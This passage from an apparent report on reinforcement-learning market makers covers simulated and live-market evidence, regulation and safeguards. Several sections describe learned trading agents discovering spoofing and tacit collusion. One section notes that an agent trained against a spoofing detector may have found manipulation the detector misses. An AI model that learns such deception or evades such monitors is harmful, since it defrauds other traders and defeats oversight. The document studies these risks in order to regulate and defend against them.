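| Neutral | 10.1% | 10.3% |
| Buy-heavy | 17.7% | 7.1% |

Suppose the market maker holds 2 shares and the book is sell-heavy. An honest sell order has a 6.7% chance of filling. If the market maker first posts a large buy order, the book becomes buy-heavy, and a sell order in the next step has a 17.7% chance of filling.

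In the model, however, the large buy order fills 18.5% of the time, and the market maker then owns a third share. Cartea and colleagues found that the market maker sometimes wants this to happen. If it doesn't mind holding inventory, it can earn half the spread on the purchase and the other half on the sale, which the tilted book makes easier. For Amazon, in the case they examined, spoofing was optimal only when the market maker preferred the large order to fill. For Cisco, spoofing was also optimal over a range of α in which the market maker preferred the order not to fill and used it only to get rid of shares.

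A small buy order would fill just as often in this model, so the only advantage of the large one is its effect on other traders.

### When spoofing pays

Cartea and colleagues proved that spoofing is the best strategy for some values of α if large orders tilt the book and the fill rates meet two conditions. First, sell orders must fill most often in a buy-heavy book and least often in a sell-heavy one, with the reverse for buy orders. Second, sell orders must fill more often than buy orders in a buy-heavy book and less often in a sell-heavy one. All six stocks they tested met these conditions, whether the market maker acted every five seconds, every second or every half-second.

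The necessary orders can be small. Microsoft had an average of 114 shares at the best bid and 119 at the best ask, so a buy order for about 125 shares would make its order book buy-heavy. For Cisco, it would take an order for about 2,000 shares.

A high inventory penalty and a narrow spread both discourage spoofing. Under a high penalty, an accidental fill reduces the algorithm's reward more, and above a certain penalty α, the algorithm won't learn to spoof when it has inventory to reduce. A narrow spread makes it cheap to trade immediately and leaves little profit in a round trip. As the spread approaches zero, the range of α that leads to spoofing disappears.

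In this model, the best strategy depends only on the ratio of the inventory penalty α to the spread, so doubling the spread has the same effect on it as halving the penalty. Spreads widen in volatile markets, so an agent with a fixed penalty would generally have more reason to spoof there, provided that fill rates kept the same pattern. If the designer raised the penalty with the square of volatility, in line with the theory of inventory risk, the penalty would grow faster than a spread that rises in proportion to volatility, and the incentive to spoof would weaken.

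Real spoofers also seem to prefer volatile assets, according to studies of exchanges in Korea and Taiwan cited by Cartea and colleagues. The Taiwanese study also found that spoofing itself raised volatility and widened spreads. These findings are patterns in trading data, which do not show whether any of the spoofers used learning programs.

The proof covers any algorithm that finds the best strategy, but it doesn't show whether a particular program would find it. The Q-learning dealers of Colliard and colleagues failed to find a much simpler improvement, undercutting a rival by one step. The model also assumes that the mid-price moves at random whatever the imbalance. In a real sell-heavy book, a buy order often fills just before the price falls, so the model probably understates the harm from accidental fills. On the other hand, it leaves out any profit from moving the price itself.

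The assumption that a large order always tilts the book matters less for some stocks than for others. When Cartea and colleagues allowed for orders that fail to tilt the book, their conditions still held for certain stocks if the order worked about half the time. For Cisco and Intel, it had to work at least 80% of the time, and in some cases 96%.

An expected fine also discourages deliberate spoofing. In the model of Cartea (2020), an investor who weighs the gains from spoofing against a possible fine spoofs less as the expected fine rises, and eventually stops. A learning agent will respond to fines only if its designer includes them in the reward.

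### Two algorithms that share the deception

Cartea and colleagues also simulated two market makers, one with an inventory penalty ten times the other's. The two could help or hinder each other, because their large orders tilt the order book when placed on the same side and cancel out when placed on opposite sides.

In one test with Cisco's fill rates, two market-making programs acted every second and started with opposite inventories. After training separately, they spoofed an average of 21 and 19 times in 50 steps. After they continued learning in the same market, the more cautious one didn't spoof at all, and the other spoofed about 11 times. The cautious program had learned to trade on the imbalance that the other created.

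Total spoofing fell in this test, but responsibility became harder to assign. An investigator would find that one firm had placed the false orders and another had profited from them through ordinary-looking trades. The programs reached this arrangement without exchanging messages, much as learning dealers can settle on wide spreads.

### Training an agent not to spoof

Byrd then let a program learn to trade in the simulated market. It used Q-learning, and its reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for each order. It could buy at the market price, post a buy order slightly below it, refresh or cancel that order, sell its shares, or do nothing. A version that could not post or cancel waiting orders made $405 a day. The full version learned to spoof and made up to $120,997 a day, depending on the size of its orders.

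To discourage this, Byrd trained a neural network to recognise spoofing from a trader's last 20 actions. The network uses only the type of each action (order or cancellation) and its direction (buy or sell), and gives a score between 0 and 1. It misclassified 37 of about 522,000 test sequences from the simulator.

Byrd then used the score in two ways. The first reduces the reward for a profitable sale, so a profit of 100 dollars counts as only 10 if the score is 0.9. The second changes how the program chooses actions. It normally picks an action with a probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the action's estimated value, and Byrd replaced Q with Q × (1 − score). Suppose an action that looks like spoofing has an estimated value of 3 and an honest one has a value of 1. The program would normally pick the action that looks like spoofing 88% of the time, but a score of 0.9 lowers that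 to 33%.

The table shows average results in dollars per day. The third column covers the nine slower imbalance traders.

| Program | Its profit | Loss of each imbalance trader | Spoofing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fixed rule | 517 | 1,654 | 0.000 |
| Learner without waiting orders | 405 | 1,776 | 0.000 |
| Unrestricted learner | 61,764 | 756,587 | 0.755 |
| Learner with reduced rewards | 19,987 | 86,130 | 0.072 |
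| Learner with corrected choices | 21,871 | 83,964 | 0.043 |

The table gives reason to doubt Byrd's conclusion that the corrected agents make a good profit without learning to spoof. The agent with corrected choices earned about 40 times as much as the honest rule, and the imbalance traders lost about 50 times as much as they did when trading alongside that rule. Its spoofing score was 94% lower than the unrestricted learner's, but its profit was only 65% lower. The recogniser had learned from variations of a single hand-written spoofer, so the agent may have found a form of manipulation that the recogniser misses.

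Byrd acknowledges that the method can discourage only behaviour that the recogniser detects, and recommends using several recognisers together. Measuring the harm directly would also help. If other traders lose far more when trading alongside the new agent than alongside an honest one, the designer should investigate even when the recogniser's score is low.

Market makers have to cancel and replace their quotes whenever the price moves, and in a volatile market they do so constantly. Taking away the agent's ability to cancel orders therefore doesn't suit them, though it would be simpler.

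### Speculators who create bubbles

Real trades can mislead other traders too. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) describes research on AI speculators that coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after a price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School did the study with Yan Ji.

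*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a simulated market with a few well-informed speculators, positive-feedback investors, and arbitrageurs with limited ability to correct prices. The speculators use reinforcement learning with a planning module, which lets them anticipate how a trade now will affect later opportunities. When feedback trading is strong, they learn to buy aggressively at the same time, create a bubble, and then sell together. They can also do the reverse and push a price too low.

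For example, suppose good news raises an asset's value from 100 to 102. The speculators keep buying until the price is 104, paying 102 on average. Feedback investors see the rise and push the price to 107. The speculators sell to them at an average of 105 as the price returns to 102, and make 3 per share. They could have made at most 2 by buying at 100 and selling at the asset's new value.

Two things make this hard to coordinate. At 107, each speculator has an incentive to sell before the others, which could end the bubble early. And if one of them breaks away before a bubble has formed, the others have few ways to punish it. Dou reports that the programs overcame both obstacles without communicating, by using rules triggered by price levels. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains that such rules support collusion in a related experiment because the programs learn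 that deviating pushes the price past a threshold, after which the others trade aggressively. Simpler Q-learning programs, which react only to past results, did not create the same bubbles.

Goldstein argues that such findings transfer well to real markets because AI agents, unlike human subjects, don't distinguish a laboratory from a real market. That removes one source of error, but the result still depends on how the other simulated investors behave. Real trend followers might stop buying after a few such losses, and real arbitrageurs might have more money than those in the model. Čekal's agents didn't distinguish a simulator from recorded data either, but they made money only in the simulator.

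Such a bubble would be dangerous for a market maker, although the speculators in this study are not market makers, because it brings a long run of purchases followed by a long run of sales. A market maker that only serves its customers owes shares while the price rises and accumulates them while the price falls. One that has instead learned to raise its quotes after every price rise starts to behave like the feedback investors.

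Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, also study an agent they call a manipulator, but they gave it that role through its reward, which includes a bonus for frequent trading. In their pilot study on hourly prices of the cryptocurrencies AAVE, Ethereum Classic and SUI, the manipulator had the fewest episodes of large losses, but its episodes lasted longest. Because its trades don't affect prices and it can't post false orders, the experiment provides little evidence about whether an agent would learn to deceive others. The experiment also has no market makers that learn.

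### Whose intention counts

Many definitions of manipulation depend on purpose. *Detecting spoofing in high frequency trading using machine learning techniques* (2024) quotes Pirrong's definition of it as intentional conduct that moves prices away from their competitive level. The US Dodd-Frank Act defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. A learned policy is a set of numbers that make some actions more likely than others. It contains no statement of purpose, and its designer may have wanted only profit.

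American law may leave a gap. Byrd points out that, under guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which enforces the Dodd-Frank rule, reckless trading is not spoofing. A firm whose agent learned to spoof by accident might therefore not have broken that rule. Cartea and colleagues add that the rule covers only commodities markets and that its wording doesn't fit a market maker that hopes its large order will fill. In American stock markets, prosecutors can use section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act, which requires a purpose of inducing others to trade. Cartea and colleagues consider the case law on spoofing under that section unclear.

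European law puts more weight on effects. Article 12(2)(c) of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers orders, including those placed by algorithms, that give or are likely to give a false signal about supply or demand. An authority can apply this test to a learned policy without considering intent.

Goldstein argues that regulators may have to change their approach, because algorithms can coordinate without the communication or intent that investigators traditionally look for. One reply is that a firm is responsible for what its systems do, so the law doesn't need to find intent in the program itself. The firm chose the reward and the available actions, it can see every order the program sends, and it keeps the profit. EU rules already require firms to test that their algorithms don't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. If a test reveals spoofing and the firm runs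 the program anyway, it would struggle to claim that the spoofing was accidental.

Holding firms responsible for effects alone could penalise honest market makers, who also post large orders and cancel most of them. If every cancelled order that moved the price could bring a fine, they would quote less, especially in volatile markets. Regulators would need a way to distinguish honest cancellations from manipulative ones.

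A firm could use a simulator to check why its agent posts large orders, by rerunning the agent in a market where other traders don't react to them. An agent that posts large orders to trade those shares would still have a reason to post them. In the model of Cartea and colleagues, the large order would lose its only advantage over a small one. If the agent stops posting large orders in this market, their value came from misleading other traders, whatever its designer intended.

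## What is known from live markets

Simulations can show what a learned market maker might do, but not whether anyone uses one in live markets. Some of the best evidence on this comes from the Netherlands, where an unusually large number of firms trade with their own money and the regulator has asked several of them how their algorithms work.

### What four Dutch trading firms used

In 2022 the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) sent questionnaires to four major trading firms (AFM, *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*) and then interviewed their specialists. The firms traded at high speed, mainly as market makers or through arbitrage, which means profiting from price differences between related assets. The AFM's resulting report, *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, found that 80–100% of their algorithms for shares and futures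 used some machine learning. None of the firms used reinforcement learning.

The firms mostly used supervised learning, in which a model learns from past descriptions of the order book, each paired with the price that followed, and adjusts its weights until its predictions are close to those prices. The models ranged from simple regressions to neural networks and often had hundreds or thousands of inputs, such as volumes, recent price trends, volatility and the imbalance between buy and sell orders. But a hand-written rule decided how to act on each prediction, and that rule could only send, change or cancel orders.

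Suppose a model predicts that the mid-price will rise from 100.25 to 100.35 in the next second, and the rule is to quote 0.25 on either side of the prediction. The program then bids 100.10 and asks 100.60. Anyone who reads the rule knows that the spread will always be 0.50. A reinforcement-learning agent given the same inputs could choose the quotes itself, and its designer would not know in advance which ones it would pick.

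The AFM noticed that this difference muddles survey answers. A firm whose hand-written program relies on a learned prediction may answer "no" when asked whether it trades with machine learning, because the learned part doesn't trade.

False orders can mislead a supervised model that relies on the order book, just as they can mislead a learned policy. The AFM warns that such deception might go unnoticed for longer, because the order-book imbalance may enter the model in ten different combinations with other inputs. A program can learn to spoof, however, only if it chooses its own actions. The firms thought that their price-prediction models did not add to this risk, but both they and the AFM considered it substantial for reinforcement learning, at least if applied naively.

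The report doesn't explain why the firms had avoided reinforcement learning, although most of them thought it might become promising. One likely reason is that predictions are much easier to test. A firm can compare yesterday's predictions with yesterday's prices without guessing which of its quotes would have filled or how rivals would have reacted.

Four firms are a small sample, and the AFM says that they do not represent high-frequency trading in general. The findings are also four years old. The AFM's newer survey, *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), found that 13 institutions used reinforcement learning, or 29% of those using machine learning. The earlier study found no reinforcement learning. The AFM nevertheless describes its new results as in line with that study, which is true of supervised learning, still the most common technique.

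The increase may have nothing to do with market making. The new survey, from the first half of 2025, covered 323 institutions, including fund managers, investment firms and trading venues, and the AFM doesn't report what the 13 used reinforcement learning for. Only 26 of the firms that used AI or planned to were proprietary traders, the category that includes the big market makers, and anywhere from none to all of the 13 could be among them.

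### Learned policies in related jobs

Reinforcement learning has been used in live markets for two tasks close to market making. In September 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) allowed the Nasdaq stock exchange to use a learned policy to set waiting times for certain orders. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2023) describes the policy in more detail than trading firms usually provide about their own.

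The orders are hidden from other traders and trade at the mid-price, but only after a short wait. In the basic version, both parties must wait, so someone who hopes to sell just before the price falls may find that the mid-price has already dropped. A longer wait gives more protection but means the investor misses some trades. A market maker faces a similar choice when it sets its spread.

Nasdaq trained the policy in a simulation based on data from the first quarter of 2022, using 380 of the 6,257 securities in which investors placed these orders. The policy earned rewards for filling more orders or for reducing losses from price moves after a fill. Every 30 seconds, it uses 142 kinds of data about a security and either keeps the wait the same or lengthens or shortens it by 0.25 or 0.50 milliseconds. In normal conditions, the wait stays between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds. The policy tended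 to lengthen the wait when signs of volatility increased, such as more variable prices and wider spreads.

A hand-written rule takes over when the best prices have been extraordinarily unstable over the past three seconds, raising the wait to 12 milliseconds for three quarters of a second. The policy could not react that quickly by itself, because it needs three decisions, which take at least a minute, to raise the wait from its starting value of 1.25 milliseconds to the policy's maximum of 2.5. Nasdaq considered updating the wait with every order but found that too difficult at the speed of its systems. Speed may be an obstacle for learned market makers too, although a firm could use a slow policy to set the width of the spread and a fast program to keep the quotes centred on the price.

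In simulation, the policy filled 20.3% more orders than a fixed wait of 10 milliseconds and reduced losses after fills by 11.4%. Nasdaq calculated these figures before the SEC approved the policy, so they don't show how it performed in live trading. They also don't show how much of the benefit came from learning. The policy's longest normal wait is a quarter of the fixed wait, and a shorter fixed wait might also have filled more orders.

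The second system is Aiden, which the Canadian bank RBC uses to buy and sell shares for clients. It launched in autumn 2020, according to WatersTechnology's *Inside RBC's Aiden project* (2021). If a client wants to buy 100,000 shares by the end of the day, for example, Aiden decides how aggressively to trade at each moment, from waiting to buying immediately at the best ask. Another program turns that decision into orders.

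RBC Borealis, the bank's research institute, says Aiden learns with PPO in a simulator built from historical data. Several of the simulated market makers also used PPO. Aiden's reward depends on how its prices compare with the average price of all trades in the same period. A promotional article in The TRADE says Aiden adapts quickly to volatile markets, but this is an advertising claim rather than a test result.

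Aiden shows that a large bank is willing to let a learned policy influence real orders, but its job is easier than market making in one important way. If the whole market falls by 5% while Aiden is buying, the average price it has to match falls too, whereas a market maker that has just bought shares bears the loss.

No firm seems to have published live results from a market maker that learned its quotes by reinforcement learning. The strategy that Zhong and colleagues developed with a trading firm came close, but their paper reports only backtest results.

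### AI agents in British finance

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank of England published in October with the Financial Conduct Authority, surveyed banks, insurers, investment firms and others about AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part and 105 of them completed the full survey. The table shows the answers of those 105, and a firm could appear in more than one row.

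| How the firm uses AI agents | Share of firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| To support human decisions | 80% | 84 |
| To act within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| To act with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| To start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% | 2 |

No more than 9% expected to use agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, even counting plans for the coming year.

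These figures cover AI agents of every kind, most commonly ones that helped with office work and programming, so they don't show how many learned market makers there are. The 2% can't measure automated trading either, because market-making programs have sent orders without human approval for many years. A program that follows Avellaneda and Stoikov's formulas acts with little human involvement, but people wouldn't normally call it an AI agent. Firms probably reported such programs as ordinary trading systems, if they reported them at all, and may have done the same with learned ones.

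The same ambiguity affects a claim in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report on a *Financial Times* article. The report lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI make trading decisions on its own. Whether this rules out a learned quoting policy depends on what the firms mean by AI. A bank could forbid a chatbot-style agent from buying shares and still let a neural network set its bid-ask spreads.

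### Why outsiders can't recognise a learned policy

Public exchange data rarely show who placed an order, and the order alone doesn't show how a program chose its price. Suppose two market makers post identical quotes, both widening their spreads from 0.50 to 1.00 when volatility doubles. One uses a formula with an up-to-date estimate of volatility, and the other learned to do this in a simulator. Even a sudden change in behaviour wouldn't show which one was trained, since it could follow from retraining or from an employee changing a number in the formula.

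An outsider could try to provoke a response that only a learned policy would give, for example by placing an unusual combination of orders. But nobody knows of a response that all learned policies share, and placing orders just to see how others react is close to spoofing.

Regulators can see more, but they aren't automatically told when a firm starts using a learned market maker. In the Netherlands, firms must notify the AFM when they start or stop algorithmic trading, according to the AFM's *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026). A firm that already trades algorithmically doesn't have to send a new notice when it replaces a formula with a learned policy. It must still assess its algorithms every year, and the AFM asks some firms for the resulting reports. To find out how common learned market makers are, a regulator could add a question about whether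 a person, a formula or a learned policy chooses the quotes.

### What automated market makers did in earlier crashes

Records of past crashes show how automated market makers as a group behaved under stress, but not which of them had learned their rules.

The best-documented case is the US market crash of 6 May 2010. A joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission describes how a large investor's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program was set to make up 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading firms bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

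In one 14-second period, the fast firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined inventory. Buy orders waiting in the book fell to less than 1% of that morning's level. The exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

Kirilenko and colleagues, who studied the same futures market with data that identified each trader's account, found that these fast firms kept trading in much the same way as on other days. The firms kept their inventories small, as the learning agents in many of the simulations did, which protected them but left them unable to absorb a large sale. Because they kept trading, the share of time spent quoting, which Wang and colleagues reported for their simulated market makers, would not have revealed the problem.

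In individual shares, many firms did withdraw. Their systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, and staff then had to decide whether the data were reliable and whether the firm could bear more risk. Some firms widened their quotes, some offered fewer shares and some left. In certain shares, the only bids left were placeholders as low as one cent, which market makers had posted to meet a formal duty to quote and never expected to fill. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those moments earlier.

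US government bonds had a similar shock on 15 October 2014, when the yield on ten-year bonds fell by 16 hundredths of a percentage point and rebounded within 12 minutes. According to the joint report by five American agencies, two groups of market makers protected themselves differently. Banks widened their spreads and at times stopped offering bonds for sale. Fast trading firms kept their spreads narrow but offered smaller quantities, so their service looked almost normal judged by the best prices alone, but an investor with a large order would have found fewer bonds available at those prices.

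The crypto crash of 10 October 2025 exposed market makers to another danger, that an exchange would close their profitable positions. Prices fell after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, and the data company CoinGlass counted more than 19 billion dollars of leveraged positions that exchanges forcibly closed within a day. When the losers' deposits don't cover their losses, some crypto exchanges also close the positions of traders on the winning side. If a market maker owns 10 bitcoins on one exchange and owes 10 on another, a price change doesn't affect it. But if the second exchange closes its position, the market maker is left with 10 bitcoins in a falling market. It then loses 10,000 dollars each time the price drops another 1,000 dollars, even if its program worked correctly. Training on a single simulated exchange would not include this situation.

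There is also evidence that market makers withdraw together on less extreme days. Anand and Venkataraman used Toronto Stock Exchange records that identify individual traders, and found that market makers scaled back in unison when conditions were unfavourable, which made liquidity dry up in many shares at once. The firms did not need to share a program or an agreement to do this, since they all faced the same conditions.

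Learned policies could make this better or worse. The AFM thought herding "not unlikely" among the firms it studied because their models use similar information from the order book, although it did not test this. Policies trained on the same recorded crashes might also learn to leave the market at the same time. But separately trained policies can differ a great deal, as Wang and colleagues' agents did. Crash records can't show whether learned policies help or hurt as long as nobody knows which market makers were using them.

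### Knight Capital's faulty release

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about 460 million dollars because of faulty software. Knight was a large market maker, but the faulty program sent customers' orders to exchanges and used no machine learning. The case is still relevant because firms also have to install and supervise learned policies.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces Knight's failure to an update for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which was still present on the eighth server. When the market opened, that server began sending orders through the old function, which could no longer recognise when a customer's order was complete and so kept sending more.

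City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) reports that Knight sent four million orders in 45 minutes, almost 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded more than 397 million shares. Its tool for monitoring risk was not connected to the system that sent the orders, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, so trading didn't stop automatically when the firm exceeded its limits.

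Knight's staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, so those servers began to use the old function as well.

Much of this could happen to a learned market maker. A policy works only with the right software, and one server could easily be left with an old version of either. The policy could also receive inputs in the wrong units. If it was trained on inventory measured in lots of 100 shares and the new software reports single shares, it would treat a position of 5 lots as 500 lots.

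Missing information about fills would be just as dangerous. Suppose a market maker buys 5 shares at a time but its software stops recording the purchases. The policy receives an inventory of zero and sets its quotes accordingly. After 100 purchases, the market maker owns 500 shares and still isn't trying to sell them. Good training doesn't prevent this, because the quotes would be sensible for a market maker with no inventory.

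Learned policies may also need more frequent releases. Nasdaq retrains its policy every week and installs the new version only if it performs better than the old one. This is sensible in a changing market, but it creates up to 52 chances a year to install a version incorrectly. Returning to the previous version after a problem isn't necessarily safe, as Knight's attempt to remove its new code showed.

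Other parts of the Knight case don't apply to learned policies. Knight's software contained a specific defect that an engineer could find and correct. A learned policy can lose money even if all its code is right and every server has the correct file, because the market differs from the one it trained in. Its orders may also look normal, whereas Knight's stood out because there were so many. A market maker whose spread is too narrow could lose a little on each fill for days before anyone is sure that this is more than bad luck.

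The Knight case is also relevant to a disagreement between the AFM and the firms it studied. Most of the firms were not very worried about being unable to explain their models, because they thought monitoring their algorithms' behavior was enough. Knight's losses partly support this view, since an automatic limit on orders or positions could have stopped the program early without anyone understanding the fault. But the AFM also expects firms to be able to explain disorderly trading, and the case shows why that matters. Knight's staff could see that something was wrong, but because they misunderstood the cause, their first remedy spread the fault to seven more servers.

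## Safeguards, rules and the proposals of central banks

A learned market maker needs automatic limits like the ones that could have stopped Knight Capital's program. Firms should also introduce it to the market gradually, because neither a simulator nor a backtest can show how real traders will respond to it.

### From the laboratory to full size

A firm can begin by testing the finished policy on turbulent periods that it kept out of training, such as the days after the tariff announcements of April 2025. It should keep out whole episodes, because training on one minute of a crash makes the next minute an easier test. Even a perfect result is weak evidence. If the policy stays within its loss limit in five unseen episodes, its failure rate could be as high as 45%, since a policy with that rate would pass all five tests about one time in twenty. If it passes 20 tests, the figure falls to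 14%, but few firms have records of 20 separate crises in the same market.

The test should also include small changes to the data. In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), describes an image-recognition network that correctly identified a panda. After researchers altered the picture too slightly for people to notice, the network confidently identified a gibbon. Hall asks whether a tiny change in prices could similarly flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell". A firm can check for this by changing the recorded volumes by 1% and seeing whether the policy's quotes jump.

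Next, the policy runs on live data without sending orders, which traders call paper trading. This reveals faults such as an input in the wrong units or a calculation that takes too long. It also shows how often live conditions fall outside the range in the training data. But the policy takes its own inventory as an input, and without sending orders it never builds any. If the software always reports an inventory of zero, the firm never sees how the policy would behave with 400 shares to sell in a falling market. If the software simulates fills, it must estimate which quotes would have traded, as a backtest does.

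The firm then trades in very small amounts, because only real orders produce real fills. Suppose the backtest predicted an average gain of 0.5 cents a share, measured against the mid-price 30 seconds after each fill, and results vary between fills with a standard deviation of 5 cents. After 400 fills, the standard error is 0.25 cents, just small enough to distinguish a gain of 0.5 cents from zero. The firm would need about 10,000 fills to detect that the true average is 0.4 cents instead of 0.5, or more if many of the fills belong to the same price move.

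The firm can't learn from small orders how others will react to large ones, so it has to repeat the comparison as it increases the size. If it starts at 1% of full size and doubles every two weeks, it reaches full size after 14 weeks, or 70 trading days. If 2% of days are turbulent and they occur independently, there is a 24% chance that none of those 70 days is turbulent. The real chance is higher because turbulent days tend to cluster. The policy could reach full size without having traded in the turbulent conditions that worry the firm most, and after quiet months that have led people to trust it. A better rule would allow the last increases only after the policy has traded through a set number of turbulent days.

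### Limits the policy can't change

A firm can place an ordinary program with hand-written limits between the policy and the exchange. This program sends or rejects the policy's quotes. The settings below are examples for a small market maker.

| Control | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position limit | 500 shares | a policy that keeps buying in a falling market | repeated losses on small positions |
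| Loss limit | $2,000 a day | a spread that is slightly too narrow, fill after fill | a price jump that goes past the limit at once |
| Price limit | 2% from the last trade | quotes based on wrong units or old data | a bad quote close to the market price |
| Message limit | 100 a second | a program stuck in a loop | slow mistakes |
| Kill switch | pressed by staff or triggered automatically | faults that no other limit foresaw | losses on shares the firm already holds |

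Knight's program sent almost 1,500 orders a second, so this message limit would have stopped it in less than a tenth of a second. But an honest market maker also sends many messages when prices move quickly, and a limit set too low would block it at those times. The price limit can also block sensible quotes in a real crash if the reference price is out of date.

A position limit has to count unfilled orders. If the firm holds 450 shares and has bids for 50 on each of two exchanges, both bids may fill and leave it with 550. The limit should also use the exchanges' own records of fills. If it relies on the same software as the policy, a fault that leaves purchases out of the policy's data will leave them out of the limit's data too.

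A kill switch cancels the firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones, but it doesn't sell anything. A firm that presses it while holding 500 shares still loses 500 dollars for every dollar the price drops. A person or a much simpler program must then close the position.

The policy should train with the same limits in place, because otherwise it will first encounter rejected orders in live trading. However, if the simulator caps the recorded loss at the loss limit, the policy learns to gamble whenever it is close to that limit. Suppose the limit is 2,000 dollars, the policy has lost 1,950, and it could take a bet that wins or loses 200 with equal probability. The bet is worth nothing on average. But if the simulator ends the session at the limit and records a loss of exactly 2,000, the possible results are −1,750 and −2,000, which average −1,875, so the bet appears to gain 75 dollars. Recording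 the full loss of 2,150 removes this incentive.

Firms can also avoid part of the problem by leaving fewer decisions to the learned program. Hall suggests that it may be less dangerous to use deep learning to find new trading signals and more traditional algorithms to act on them, which he understood firms were already doing in 2024. The four Dutch firms that the AFM studied worked in much the same way.

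### When many firms share a limit

A loss limit can protect one firm but hurt the market when many firms have one. Suppose a firm owns 1,000 shares priced at 100 dollars and sells them all once it has lost 2,000 dollars, at a price of 98. If the price later falls to 90, the limit has saved the firm about 8,000 dollars.

Now suppose ten firms each own 1,000 shares. Their loss limits rise in steps of 200 dollars, from 2,000 to 3,800, and each sale of 1,000 shares pushes the price down by 30 cents. Bad news lowers the price to 98, and the first firm sells. The price drops to 97.70, which puts the second firm past its limit of 2,200. Its sale lowers the price to 97.40 and forces out the third. All ten firms end up selling, and the price falls to 95. Together they lose 35,000 dollars. If none had sold and the price had stayed at 98, they would have lost 20,000.

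If the limits had been 400 dollars apart, only the first firm would have sold. The price would have stopped at 97.70, where the second firm would have lost 2,300 dollars, less than its limit of 2,400. The chain continues only while each sale moves the price far enough to push the next firm past its limit. When the firms are market makers, each exit may also remove bids from the order book, which would make later sales move the price more than earlier ones and could prolong a chain that would otherwise have ended.

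Hall warns that similar risk-management and stop-loss practices can produce this kind of correlated selling, and cites flash crashes among high-frequency firms as the precedent. He worries that the same behaviour could spread from fast market makers to algorithms with much larger positions.

A gentler limit would reduce the danger. A market maker that reached it could withdraw its bid and keep offering its shares at the best ask, selling to buyers as they arrive. Its own sales would then be less likely to push the price down, but it would carry the risk for longer. A single firm has little reason to accept that extra risk for the benefit of the others.

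### Freezing the policy or letting it learn

A frozen policy still reacts to what it observes, but the rule it follows no longer changes. If it learned to widen its quotes when volatility rises, it will keep doing so. The firm knows it is trading with the version it tested, but the policy can't adapt when the market starts to work differently.

A policy that keeps learning can adapt, but it may lose what it learned earlier. Hall describes this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in which new training completely overwrites relationships a network had learned. This can happen quickly. If each new result moves an estimate 1% of the way towards itself, after 250 results from calm markets everything learned before them counts for only 8% of the estimate. A program that stores a separate estimate for turbulent conditions would keep that estimate unchanged through the calm period. In a neural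 network, however, calm and turbulent conditions share many weights, so training on calm days can also change the quotes the policy would post in a crash, perhaps without anyone noticing until the next crash.

Live learning creates other risks for a market maker. It has to experiment with real money to learn whether different quotes would earn more. A manipulator could also trade at a small loss for a while to teach it a bad habit, and then exploit that habit. If its rivals are learning too, it may learn that undercutting them leads to a price war.

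A compromise is to freeze the policy while it trades, retrain a copy on new data mixed with data from old crises, and release the copy only after it passes the full set of tests. Nasdaq's weekly retraining of its waiting-time policy roughly follows this pattern. A policy that changes once a week can't adapt during a 20-minute crash, but one that did would be learning from very few, very unusual trades, so the compromise looks like the safer choice for most market makers.

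### What the rules require

The American market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, makes several of these limits compulsory. The SEC adopted it in 2010 for brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Their systems must automatically reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, that have an unreasonable price or size, or that look like duplicates. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC's case against Knight was its first under this rule. The rule applies no matter how a program chooses its orders, so it covers a learned policy in the same way as a formula.

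The European rules on algorithmic trading, called RTS 6, go further into how firms develop their programs. They date from 2017 and require a firm to do the following:

- test an algorithm before using it or substantially changing it, in an environment separate from live trading
- introduce it with preset limits on the number of securities, the size and number of orders, the positions and the trading venues
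- block orders that break limits on price, value, volume or number of messages
- be able to cancel all its waiting orders immediately
- monitor trading in real time and review its algorithms every year

The yearly review includes a stress test with twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months. This checks whether the computers can cope with a busy market, but gives little evidence of whether the policy would quote sensibly in one. RTS 6 also suits a frozen policy better than one that keeps learning. If the policy changes slightly after every trade, each change may be too small to count as substantial, yet after a month the firm could be using a very different policy from the one it tested.

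A separate set of European rules, RTS 8, covers whether market makers keep quoting. A firm must sign an agreement with an exchange if, on at least half of the trading days in a month, it posts competitive buy and sell quotes of similar size for at least half of the trading hours. The agreement obliges it to quote for at least half of the trading hours every day. On an exchange open for eight and a half hours, a market maker could therefore meet this requirement by quoting only during the calmest four and a quarter hours.

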